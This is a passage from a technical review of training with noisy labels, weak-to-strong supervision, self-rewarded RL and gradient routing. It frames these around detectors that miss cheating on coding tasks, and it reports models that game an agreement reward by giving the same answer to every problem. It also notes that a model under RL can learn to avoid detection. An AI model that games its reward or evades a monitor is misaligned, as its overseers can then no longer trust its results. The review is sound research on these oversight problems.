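A deep network can fit even random labels. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Arpit and colleagues (2017) that networks tend to fit correctly labeled examples first. Correctly labeled pictures of dogs have features in common, so learning from one helps with the others. A dog picture with a random wrong label lacks the features shared by other pictures with that label, so the network has to memorize it separately. Accuracy on new images therefore rises while the network learns the common features and falls once it memorizes the mislabeled pictures.

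Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, recorded both phases on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They corrupted the training labels in three ways and trained an image network for 100 passes through the data. With a nominal 40% of labels corrupted, ordinary training gave these accuracies on new images:

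| How the wrong labels arise | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Random class | 87.9% | 71.3% |
| Similar class | 90.0% | 79.9% |
| Depends on the individual image | 82.7% | 54.5% |

Errors toward a similar class are systematic, yet they did the least damage here. At a 40% error rate, the right label is still more common than the wrong one. At 60%, the wrong label is more common, and even the best accuracy falls to 72.0%, compared with 82.5% for random classes. This may also explain the last row. If errors depend on the image, some recognizable kinds of images can have mostly wrong labels even though the average error rate is 40%, and a network that learns the most common label for those images learns the wrong one. The same reversal happens when a detector misses more than half of some recognizable kind of cheating.

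Errors in real data are also harder to find. *Is your noise correction noisy?* (Albert, Arazo and colleagues, 2022) compared several measures for spotting wrong labels, such as a high training loss or disagreement with similar images. All worked about equally well on artificial errors, and all did much worse on mislabeled images from the web. The two tests used different image collections, so the type of error may not account for the whole difference.

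### Networks that relabel their own data

Because early predictions are often better than the labels, many methods replace suspicious labels with those predictions. This risks confirmation bias. Arazo and colleagues reduced it in their image classifier by training on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, which discourages extreme confidence, and by including a minimum number of trusted labels in every batch.

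This risk remains even when the original errors are removed. DivideMix discards labels that the network fits poorly and trains on pseudo-labels in their place. Chen, Cheng and colleagues followed its predictions on CIFAR-10 with 90% random label noise. The network learned only a small fraction of the wrong labels it had been given, so the filter worked. But throughout training, it predicted a different wrong class for a large share of the images, and it went on to train on these new errors.

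Their alternative, Robust LR, never discards a label completely. Its training target is

$$y^*=w\,\tilde y+(1-w)\,\hat y,$$

where $\tilde y$ is the given label, $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label and $w$ is the estimated probability that the given label is right. Two networks train side by side, and each one's loss determines $w$ for the other. In the same test, this left far fewer failed corrections.

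Albert and colleagues instead gave little weight to doubtful pseudo-labels. They corrupted 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Accuracy was 66.3% without correction, 74.5% when pseudo-labels replaced all the labels that looked wrong, and 75.6% when doubtful pseudo-labels also got less weight. Most of the gain came from pseudo-labeling itself, despite its errors. Wrong pseudo-labels became harder to recognize as training continued and confirmation bias grew, so this kind of filter is most useful early.

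### Strong students of weak teachers

In the experiments above, the student starts with little or no knowledge of the task. A pretrained language model may already know how to do the task, and imperfect labels may only have to show it which task is meant. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained a small model on correct labels, let it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is

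$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}},$$

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, they could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size, but recovered almost none with the smallest teachers. On predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

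The students also copied their teachers' errors. When a teacher was much weaker than its student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it finished its first pass through the data. The student had not seen any example twice, so it must have been learning errors that followed a pattern. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels.

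Agreement between student and teacher is another sign of copying, and Burns and colleagues often found that it was noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, at least 10 points of that agreement must be on wrong labels. The student has therefore copied at least a third of the teacher's mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did. Li and Cai's theorem allows the opposite, since a more capable student can represent more of its teacher's errors. The training may explain the difference. Burns and colleagues used limited data and few passes, which gives a student little opportunity to learn errors that are hard to imitate. In their first experiments with artificial errors, students improved more on their teachers when the errors were harder to imitate, which supports this explanation.

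The most successful change to the training was to add a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When teacher and student were close in size, it helped little or did harm. Greater confidence in its own predictions also drives a model's confirmation bias, so this loss is useful only if the student is already more capable than its teacher. The research group EleutherAI later tried several changes to the method and saw possible signs of a consistent benefit only from this one.

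Burns and colleagues also measured what student models had learned separately from what they output. They used correct labels to train linear classifiers on the internal activations of several models. The classifiers reached 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models that had first been trained on a weak teacher's labels. Training the full models on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the weak labels had made the true distinction easier to read from the students' activations, and the classifiers trained on those activations were more accurate than the students' own answers.

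Later work mostly tries to limit which of the teacher's labels the student learns from or how long it trains on them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds that favor an accurate, well-calibrated teacher and a student that is not trained too long. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* proposes a second round of training on the examples where the student is most confident.

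*SwS* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A generally weaker teacher supplied the answers, and a filter removed problems on which the student and teacher consistently disagreed. The student still improved. However, consistent disagreement can also mean that the teacher is right and the student is always wrong, so the filter keeps the student from training on the teacher's errors but leaves some of the student's own errors uncorrected.

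### Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Reinforcement learning can work without a teacher. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter math model write 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer became the pseudo-label. Solutions with that answer earned a reward of 1 and all others earned 0. New majority answers replaced the old ones as the model changed.

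At first, this worked almost as well as training on correct answers. With each of three training collections, the model's accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. For two of the collections, that peak matched the best result from training on correct answers. On the third and hardest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers continued to help.

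After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly to the end of a problem and then gave "0" as its answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why agreement grows whether or not the answer is right. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimized the reward for that answer, the new probability would be

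$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% probability would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, even if that answer is wrong.

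To see this on single problems, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems with a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

They also compared five ways for a model to reward itself, varying settings such as the number of attempts and the strength of the penalty. Nearly every run eventually deteriorated. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because every additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Majority voting deteriorated more slowly, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model tested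 failed under prolonged training except one specialized in mathematics, which was stable only with majority voting.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Even if training mostly reinforces a model's existing answers, it can produce early gains, largely because training on some problems corrects answers to others. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the rewarded answers were mostly wrong. The model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found the same effect on a larger scale. A model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of training on the majority answers to other problems, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

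Wilson and colleagues explain this by the fact that each update combines gradients from a whole batch of problems. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output for its own problem, and the result depends on whether the errors across the batch shift the model in the same direction.

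To test this, they reversed some of the rewards for a fixed set of solutions and compared the resulting update with the one from correct rewards. They reversed the same share in both versions, choosing solutions at random in one and the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions in the other. The table gives the estimated cosine between the two average updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they oppose each other. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

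| Rewards reversed | At random | By solution length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random reversals with probability $\varepsilon$ shorten the expected update to $1-2\varepsilon$ times its length without changing its direction. At 30%, the update would be 40% as long. Reversals that follow a rule change the direction, and a larger batch does not help. If a share $\varepsilon$ of problems has wrong labels, the size of the misdirected part relative to the correct update approaches

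$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

as the batch grows. Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and of the correct gradient for one problem, while $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well each aligns across problems. If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e=0$ and the misdirected part vanishes. Majority voting came close to this ideal, with a cosine of 0.997 in the same comparison.

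Good individual updates do not guarantee a good final model. After 20 steps, training on majority-vote answers had raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer on 500 test problems from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for training on correct answers. The errors of successive updates had a small common component and accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. These runs were too short to reach the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, in which the model gives the same answer to every problem and its errors therefore clearly have a common direction.

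Randomly reversed rewards can cancel out when averaged over a large batch, because each one may push the model toward or away from any kind of solution. In gradient routing, a missed cheat with full reward always makes cheating more likely, even if the detector missed it at random, so a larger batch does not remove the effect of missed cheats on the retain parameters. Random misses are easier to handle only if the forget parameters absorb them.

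### What delays collapse

Initial accuracy makes a large difference. Shafayat and colleagues greatly delayed the collapse by training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. The model then did about as well as one trained on correct answers to the whole collection. They could select these problems without correct labels by choosing those where the largest share of the model's answers agreed.

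He and colleagues found similar differences between models when they measured how often each model's reward matched the correct one. This accuracy collapsed within 40 steps in Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, and at about step 200 in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a related model that had already trained on worked solutions, it stayed above 80% throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on correct answers.

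A poor start does not always cause a collapse. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, it became more confident in those answers but improved on other problems. The small number of problems probably prevented a collapse. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, while training on 512 or more always led to collapse. With few problems, the model soon gives the same answer in every attempt at a problem. All attempts then get the same reward, so none is above average and the updates stop. With a large supply of new problems, the updates keep pushing the model toward agreement, as they would in ordinary reinforcement learning on thousands of coding tasks.

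Keeping the labels fixed also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them, training remained stable and reached similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that such labels, though nearly as accurate as current ones, delivered much less of the update that correct labels would have given. The two results are compatible if the model learns less per step from fixed labels but cannot raise its reward by changing them. A fixed detector has the same advantage, although in reinforcement learning the model can still learn to avoid detection.

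*Co-rewarding* keeps the labels changing but also uses rephrased versions of each question. This was more stable than majority voting on the original questions, the rephrased ones or both together.

Researchers can use a few correct labels to decide when to stop training. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and correct labels for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, were enough to find a good stopping point. Stopping there preserves the early gain in accuracy but does not correct the remaining errors.

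Having the model check its own solutions may allow training to continue for longer. An experiment by He and colleagues used an arithmetic puzzle like the one in Ward and colleagues' study. The model first wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. The accuracy of these judgments fell around step 200, when the model began to exploit them, then recovered and settled above 50%. The share of correct solutions kept rising. A model that had already been trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The method's success depended on solutions being much easier to check than to find, and a detector for subtle cheating may not have that advantage.

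### Correcting labels with a small clean set

Lin and colleagues use correct labels throughout training to repair the other labels. They set aside 5,000 correctly labeled images from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Because these images have no wrong labels for a correction method to learn from, the network first estimates the wrong labels they would have received, using a second output that learns to predict the noisy labels of the other images.

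A small correction network then trains on the clean images, learning to predict the correct label from the simulated noisy label and the main network's internal features. After an initial 40 passes, the procedure applies the correction network to the noisy data and trains the main network on the results. It repeats the correction every five passes, so the corrections can improve as the features do.

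To limit the damage from a bad round, the training label combines all corrections so far:

$$\hat y_{t+1}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\omega_{t,k}\,\bar y_k .$$

Here $\bar y_0$ is the original noisy label, $\bar y_k$ is the correction from round $k$, and the weights $\omega_{t,k}$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Lin and colleagues prove that the best weights give an expected error no higher than that of the original labels or any single correction. In practice, they choose the weights using one fifth of the clean set, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

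The method nearly eliminated the late decline. With 40% image-dependent errors, its accuracy peaked at 91.4% and ended at 91.1%, while ordinary training ended at 54.5%. With 60% of labels changed to a similar class, it ended at 93.0%. In that case the noisy labels alone favor the wrong class, so the clean images must have supplied the missing information. But clean images were not enough by themselves, since another method that used them to reweight the noisy examples peaked at only 65.4%.

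Two design choices affected accuracy on CIFAR-100. With 60% random errors, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 28.3% when the correction network received the main network's final predictions instead of its internal features. This fits Burns and colleagues' finding that a network's activations can contain better information than its answers. The other choice was to combine past corrections instead of using only the latest one, which helped most when clean labels were scarce. With 40% random errors, combining them raised accuracy from 43.9% to 58.5% with ten clean images per class, and from 59.6% to 62.4% with fifty.

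The method also worked on real label errors in Clothing1M, a set of product photographs whose labels come from tags on shopping websites. Ordinary training reached 69.2% accuracy, correction with the full clean set reached 80.2%, and correction with a tenth of that set reached 78.2%.

Anchor updates are a comparable source of trusted data, but to correct a detector the way Lin and colleagues correct labels, the developer would need trusted examples of the cheating the detector misses. Ten images per class cover every class in CIFAR-100, but a random sample of coding attempts may contain almost no examples of that cheating. If 10% of attempts involve cheating and 1% of those cheats remove a check, a developer who carefully reviews 1,000 random attempts should expect to find only one removed check.

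## Pretraining experiments in which the detector misses examples at random

Researchers have tested how missed examples affect gradient routing by starting with accurate flags, hiding some of them at random, and measuring how well the network still predicts unwanted text after ablation. They usually measure this by the loss, which for a language model is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each next token (a word or part of a word). A higher loss means worse predictions.

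### Children's stories with hidden flags

Cloud and colleagues ran the original test with Expand, Route, Ablate. Their network had 28 million parameters and trained on 400,000 children's stories, a fifth of which contained a keyword such as "forest" or "tree". They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and routed updates from flagged stories toward them. Across runs, they varied the share of keyword stories whose flags they hid, and the network trained on those stories as ordinary ones.

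The routing varied by token. Common words such as "the" trained the whole network even in flagged stories. "Tree" appeared only in keyword stories, and its mask on the original neurons was −0.75, so those neurons moved away from predicting the word at three quarters of normal strength. Other words had masks in between. "Bird", for example, was about four times as common in keyword stories as in the rest, and its mask works out at about 0.27.

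Cloud and colleagues compared this with three other methods. Data filtering trains a new network without the flagged stories. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles a trained network's internal representations of flagged text. DEMix, an older modular design, gives each layer two experts, one that runs only on flagged stories and one that runs on everything else. After training, Cloud and colleagues deleted the expert for flagged stories. For each method, they measured how much the loss on keyword stories rose, both right after removal and after retraining on 64 keyword stories. The retraining tests how easily the network recovers what it lost.

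Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss more than any other method whenever some flags were missing, both before and after retraining. Filtering did worse because every story with a missing flag trained the entire filtered network. With all flags in place, RMU produced the highest loss at first, but retraining undid most of the effect, and the filtered network resisted retraining best.

DEMix failed as soon as any flags were missing. Deleting the expert for flagged stories even lowered the loss on keyword stories, because the other expert had trained on far more text, including the hidden stories, and predicted keyword stories better. Only one expert runs on each story, so the expert for flagged stories cannot help with a hidden story, and the other expert has to learn about forests by itself. This failure is the strongest evidence in the experiment that absorption depends on running both sets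 of parameters on every missed example.

However, after ablation the network predicted ordinary stories worse, and the damage grew as Cloud and colleagues routed more data. Their procedure had no anchor updates during training, only a brief repair on 64 ordinary stories afterward, so the remaining neurons received little training in working without the ablated ones.

This damage also makes the high loss on keyword stories harder to interpret. Cloud and colleagues published sample texts from versions trained on four times as many stories. When the prompt introduced a big oak tree, a network that had never seen keyword stories continued fluently but turned the tree into a character called Bob who goes shopping for thread. The routed network continued with "So one day it got a yummy" and then drifted into broken sentences. Both networks would have a high loss on a real story about an oak tree,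 so a high loss doesn't show that the routed network behaves as if it had never read one.

Two checks show that the routing did more than damage the network. In a control run, Cloud and colleagues added and deleted the same neurons without routing anything to them, and the deletion had almost no effect. They also tested whether the negative masks had simply taught the original neurons to avoid the routed words. In keyword stories, the routed network had lower loss on the routed words and higher loss on other words than a network trained only on ordinary stories. Avoidance would have produced the opposite pattern.

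### Routing a few words

In two further experiments, Cloud and colleagues routed only a handful of words and looked for effects on related ones. They never routed any other words, so the gaps in routing were systematic.

The first experiment used a 303-million-parameter language model trained on educational web pages. Each layer of such a model receives a long list of numbers, adds to it and passes it on. Whenever the next word was "California", Cloud and colleagues let the update flow through only one entry of that list in layers 6 to 18. After training, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output weights aligned with the entry. "California" came first, followed by its variants and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona. The top 300 also included "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", and apparently unrelated tokens such as "timeout" and "villain". When they shifted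 the entry by a fixed amount during text generation, four of five samples mentioned California, compared with none of five without the shift.

The entry had therefore become useful for words that nobody routed to it, which is the first step in absorption. The experiment did not test the next step, which is whether the rest of the network learned less about those words. Oregon's alignment with the entry does not show this, because names of US states have similar representations in any language model.

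The second experiment did test removal. Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of web text plus some texts on hazardous biology. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text. They then retrained it on two of the biology texts and recorded the lowest loss it reached.

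| Text | Loss before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Hazardous biology without the 20 routed tokens | 2.57 | 4.21 | 2.74 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The ablation at first raised the loss on ordinary text even more than on biology, so the large rise in the middle column is no evidence of localization. The final column is more informative, because the loss on biology stayed 0.18 above its starting point and the loss on ordinary text only 0.03. Almost all of the difference remained when Cloud and colleagues ignored the 20 routed tokens, so the removal had spread to other words. But those words occur in the same documents as the routed ones, often in the same sentence, which makes them much easier to absorb than an isolated kind of unwanted text would be.

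### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed the next version, Selective Gradient Masking. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer as forget parameters. (Attention heads are the components that let a language model use information from earlier words.) The method then sorts the training data into three pools according to the detector's verdict:

| Pool | Forget parameters while the network runs | Parameters that the example updates |
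|---|---|---|
| Confidently unwanted | On | Forget only |
| Uncertain or unlabeled | On | Forget and retain |
| Confidently wanted | Set to zero | Retain only |

The last row contains the anchor updates. Setting the forget parameters to zero also sets their outputs to zero, so they receive no gradient.

The main technical change is to mask the gradients of the parameters instead of the activations. To see why this matters, consider a layer that turns an input $x$ into neuron activations $h=\sigma(W_1x)$ and then into an output $y=W_2h$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Let $g=\partial L/\partial y$ be the error signal that reaches the layer from above. Ordinary backpropagation computes

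$$\nabla_{W_2}L=g\,h^\top,\qquad \delta=(W_2^\top g)\odot\sigma'(W_1x),\qquad \nabla_{W_1}L=\delta\,x^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=W_1^\top\delta ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Cloud and colleagues mask the activations, which amounts to setting the entries of $\delta$ that belong to retain neurons to zero. Those neurons' incoming weights in $W_1$ then stay fixed, as intended. But the formula for $\nabla_{W_2}L$ does not contain $\delta$, so a flagged example still changes the outgoing weights of the retain neurons. The signal $\partial L/\partial x$ does contain $\delta$. It loses the retain neurons' contribution, and earlier layers train on a distorted error.

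Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems because they compute all the gradients before discarding any. They also apply the mask in every layer, so no layer is left open to flagged data.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

To test the method with known labels, Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate English children's stories into Spanish. They then trained a 64-million-parameter network on both versions and tried to remove the Spanish. The forget parameters were one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. A quarter of the English stories formed the trusted pool and the rest were unlabeled. To simulate a detector with imperfect recall, they moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabeled pool. For comparison, they trained filtered models on the unlabeled and trusted pools alone.

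Loss can be misleading after ablation. A network that gives the correct Spanish word a probability of one in a billion has a loss of about 21 on that word, compared with 4.6 for a probability of 1%. A few such values can dominate the average, even if the network still ranks the possible Spanish words correctly. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted one correction for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss, using both languages but weighting English 100 times as heavily as Spanish. They applied the same correction to the filtered models.

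Filtering lost much of its effect as soon as the detector missed a few Spanish stories. With Selective Gradient Masking, the loss on Spanish declined much more slowly as recall fell, and it stayed higher than with filtering at every recall below 100%. The method also outperformed the version by Cloud and colleagues at every recall tested, with a higher loss on Spanish and a lower loss on English.

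The masked network's English was worse than that of the filtered models. When 1% of the Spanish stories were missing flags, its final English loss was about equal to the filtered network's loss 80% of the way through training. One likely reason is that most English stories also trained the forget parameters, and ablation deleted whatever English those had learned. A model that is worse overall would have a higher Spanish loss anyway, so Shilov and colleagues compared the two networks at equal English loss throughout training. The masked network had the higher Spanish loss at every point, and it ended close to a network trained on no Spanish.

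### How much the missed stories taught

A loss does not show directly how much of the missed material survived ablation. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary networks on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss of each. This gives a curve for converting any Spanish loss into an equivalent amount of Spanish text. If a network that missed $N_{\text{missed}}$ Spanish tokens ends with the same loss as an ordinary network trained on $N_{\text{equiv}}$ of them, then

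$$\text{leakage}=\frac{N_{\text{equiv}}}{N_{\text{missed}}}.$$

A filtered network has a leakage of 1 by definition, because it learns from its missed examples in the ordinary way.

In one run, the detector missed 20% of the Spanish stories, or 144 million tokens. After ablation, the network predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary network trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

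$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0067,$$

or about 0.7%. For all runs of this size in which the detector missed up to 40% of the Spanish, leakage was between 0.5% and 2%. At the upper end of both ranges, 287 million missed tokens would have taught the network as much as 5.7 million ordinarily do.

This is strong evidence that training can correct a detector's misses, but the conditions were favorable. Shilov and colleagues chose the missed stories at random, so even at 60% recall the forget parameters trained on about 430 million flagged tokens with the same topics, vocabulary and style as the missed ones. Spanish is also easy to distinguish from English after a word or two, and it made up about 61% of training tokens, far more than any realistic hazard would.

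The setup was also favorable because every missed story went into the unlabeled pool and the trusted pool contained only English. A real detector can make a confident error and place a Spanish story in the trusted pool. The forget parameters would then be off and the retain parameters would take the whole update, so absorption could not occur. The measured leakage therefore applies to a detector that misses examples but never places them in the trusted pool.

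Ward and colleagues also distinguish earlier work on gradient routing, which tested random label errors, from their own study, whose monitors have systematic blind spots. A pretraining test of such blind spots would add a third language, such as Portuguese, and never flag it. Portuguese shares many words and constructions with Spanish, so the forget parameters might absorb part of it, but the results with random misses do not show how much.

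### Whether leakage falls with scale

Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of about 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters. Larger networks had lower leakage at every level of recall. If this trend continued, gradient routing would tolerate worse detectors as models grew. They contrast this with research on data poisoning, which found that the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant with scale, so a filter would have to become ever more accurate.

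The contrast is weaker than it seems, because leakage is a proportion and the poisoning result concerns an absolute number. The largest network trained on about eight times as much data as the smallest, so at the same recall the detector also missed about eight times as many tokens. Suppose the detector missed 10 million tokens for a small network with 8% leakage and 80 million for a large one with 1% leakage. Each network would have learned as much from the missed tokens as from 800,000 ordinary ones. The amount of surviving knowledge shrinks only if leakage falls faster than the data grow.

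Each network has an embedding table, which stores one list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In the bilingual experiment, flagged Spanish stories updated this table, and ablation did not remove it. Anything the table learned from those stories counts as leakage, even though the detector caught them. Based on the published dimensions, the table holds about 83% of the parameters in the smallest network and 40% in the largest, so some of the decline may come from this difference rather than from missed examples.

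Shilov and colleagues also omitted the correction for extremely low probabilities from their leakage measurements, to simplify the comparison between network sizes. If ablation produces more of these probabilities in larger networks, those networks would have higher Spanish loss and seem to have less leakage, even if they retained just as much Spanish.

The number of forget neurons per layer stayed at 64, so their share fell from 12.5% in the smallest network to about 3% in the largest. Leakage still declined as the networks grew, which makes it less likely that the larger networks simply had more room to store Spanish separately.

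The trend is probably real for this task and these model sizes, but it is a poor basis for predictions about models thousands of times larger. Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept.

### Larger models and rarer subjects

Roland and colleagues scaled gradient routing to 5 billion parameters with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a design that adds removable modules to a shared core. General data pass through the core alone or, with a set probability, through the core and one randomly chosen module, so the core learns to work with or without the modules.

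The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their combined data was 1% of the size of the general collection of web pages, code and scientific papers, so the unwanted material was much rarer than Spanish in the bilingual experiment.

Roland and colleagues measure the result by how much ordinary training would give the same performance. Let $L(s)$ be the loss on a subject after $s$ steps of an ordinary model that trains on everything. A model with loss $\ell$ on that subject then has the compute ratio

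$$\text{CR}=\frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})},$$

where $\ell_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the ordinary model's final loss. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model is as good at the subject as the ordinary one was after 60% of its training. Even perfect filtering does not bring the ratio to zero, since much of what helps with any text comes from general data. The following results, from a small model trained on children's stories with accurate labels, illustrate the scale:

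| Method | General stories | Retained topic | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM was nearly identical to filtering. DEMix had the lowest ratio on the removed topics only because it was poor at everything. It has no shared core, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own share of the data. This second weakness appears even when the detector makes no mistakes.

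The runs from 50 million to 5 billion parameters do not show how GRAM performs with a noisy detector, because Roland and colleagues assumed accurate labels, which they assigned by document source. Virology on a general web page would have counted as general text, but filtering by the same labels would have missed it too. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and for both methods the ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language from any subject, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject and cannot be learned from general data. Filtering has no forget parameters, so better localization cannot explain its decline and is not needed to explain GRAM's similar decline.

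Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the largest sizes, 2 and 5 billion parameters. In the 5-billion run, they changed how training combined gradients from small batches, which made the model unexpectedly good at the subject it was supposed to retain. In a separate comparison at 200 million parameters, the same change raised the ratio on the retained subject from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on the removed subjects at about 0.7.

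Roland and colleagues hid labels in only one experiment, at 400 million parameters. They removed half of all labels, regardless of whether the data was general or sensitive. When a batch had no label, the core and all four modules ran and learned from it. Filtering treated unlabeled data as general, as did a method that first trains a shared model and then adds a separate small adapter for each subject.

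After all four modules were removed, GRAM's ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio on general data was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. With three runs per method, the confidence intervals on the sensitive subjects were about ±0.01.

GRAM's core ended up worse at the sensitive subjects than the filtered model, even though it received more updates from sensitive text. Every unlabeled batch changed the core, and so did half of the labeled batches from sensitive subjects, because Roland and colleagues use a loose mask. The only sensitive data the filtered model trained on was unlabeled. The presence of the modules during the core's updates must have changed what it learned from them. Absorption predicts this, although Roland and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism directly.

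The amount of flagged data was also modest. At this size, each sensitive subject had about 20 million tokens, half of them labeled. A further experiment with the children's stories hints at how little is enough. Roland and colleagues kept the total amount of data from removable topics fixed and divided it among 4 to 20 topics, each with its own module. With more topics, each module had less data to learn from and removal became somewhat less complete, with ratios on removed topics between about 0.65 and 0.74. Performance on general stories barely changed. The labels in this experiment were accurate, so it doesn't show whether missing flags do more harm when flagged data is scarce.

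### Redirecting missed examples after training

Gradient routing requires the developer to set aside forget parameters before or during training. But a developer may discover the problem only after training, and may then find only some of the bad data. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, address this case for image classifiers trained on corrupted examples. Their "discovery rate" is the fraction of corrupted data that the developer knows about, and it plays the same role as a detector's recall.

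One way to repair the model is to suppress what it learned from the known corrupted examples while training it further on the rest of the data to preserve its accuracy. This teaches the corruption again, because the rest includes all the corrupted examples that nobody has found. Leaving out the rest of the data avoids this but lowers accuracy.

An earlier version of the paper, *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025), describes a way to keep using the data. The developer adds new parameters to the finished model. Undiscovered examples will still reintroduce the corruption during the repair, but the procedure steers the corruption's effect into the new parameters, which the developer then removes. The procedure counteracts the known corrupted examples with an adapted form of negative preference optimization, which makes a language model less likely to produce particular answers.

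The repair works on the same principle as Expand, Route, Ablate, but the new parameters are added after the corruption has spread through the original weights, so it must undo old learning as well as redirect new learning. Shilov and colleagues report that both methods still worked when the developer knew of only half the harmful examples, while filtering failed.

Schoepf and colleagues also vary how regular the corrupted data are, because a model may have to memorize irregular errors one by one but can learn a repeated pattern as a general rule. Regularity is separate from the discovery rate, and neither specifies whether the undiscovered examples are a random sample or a kind that the detector consistently misses.

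## Pretraining experiments with false alarms and real classifiers

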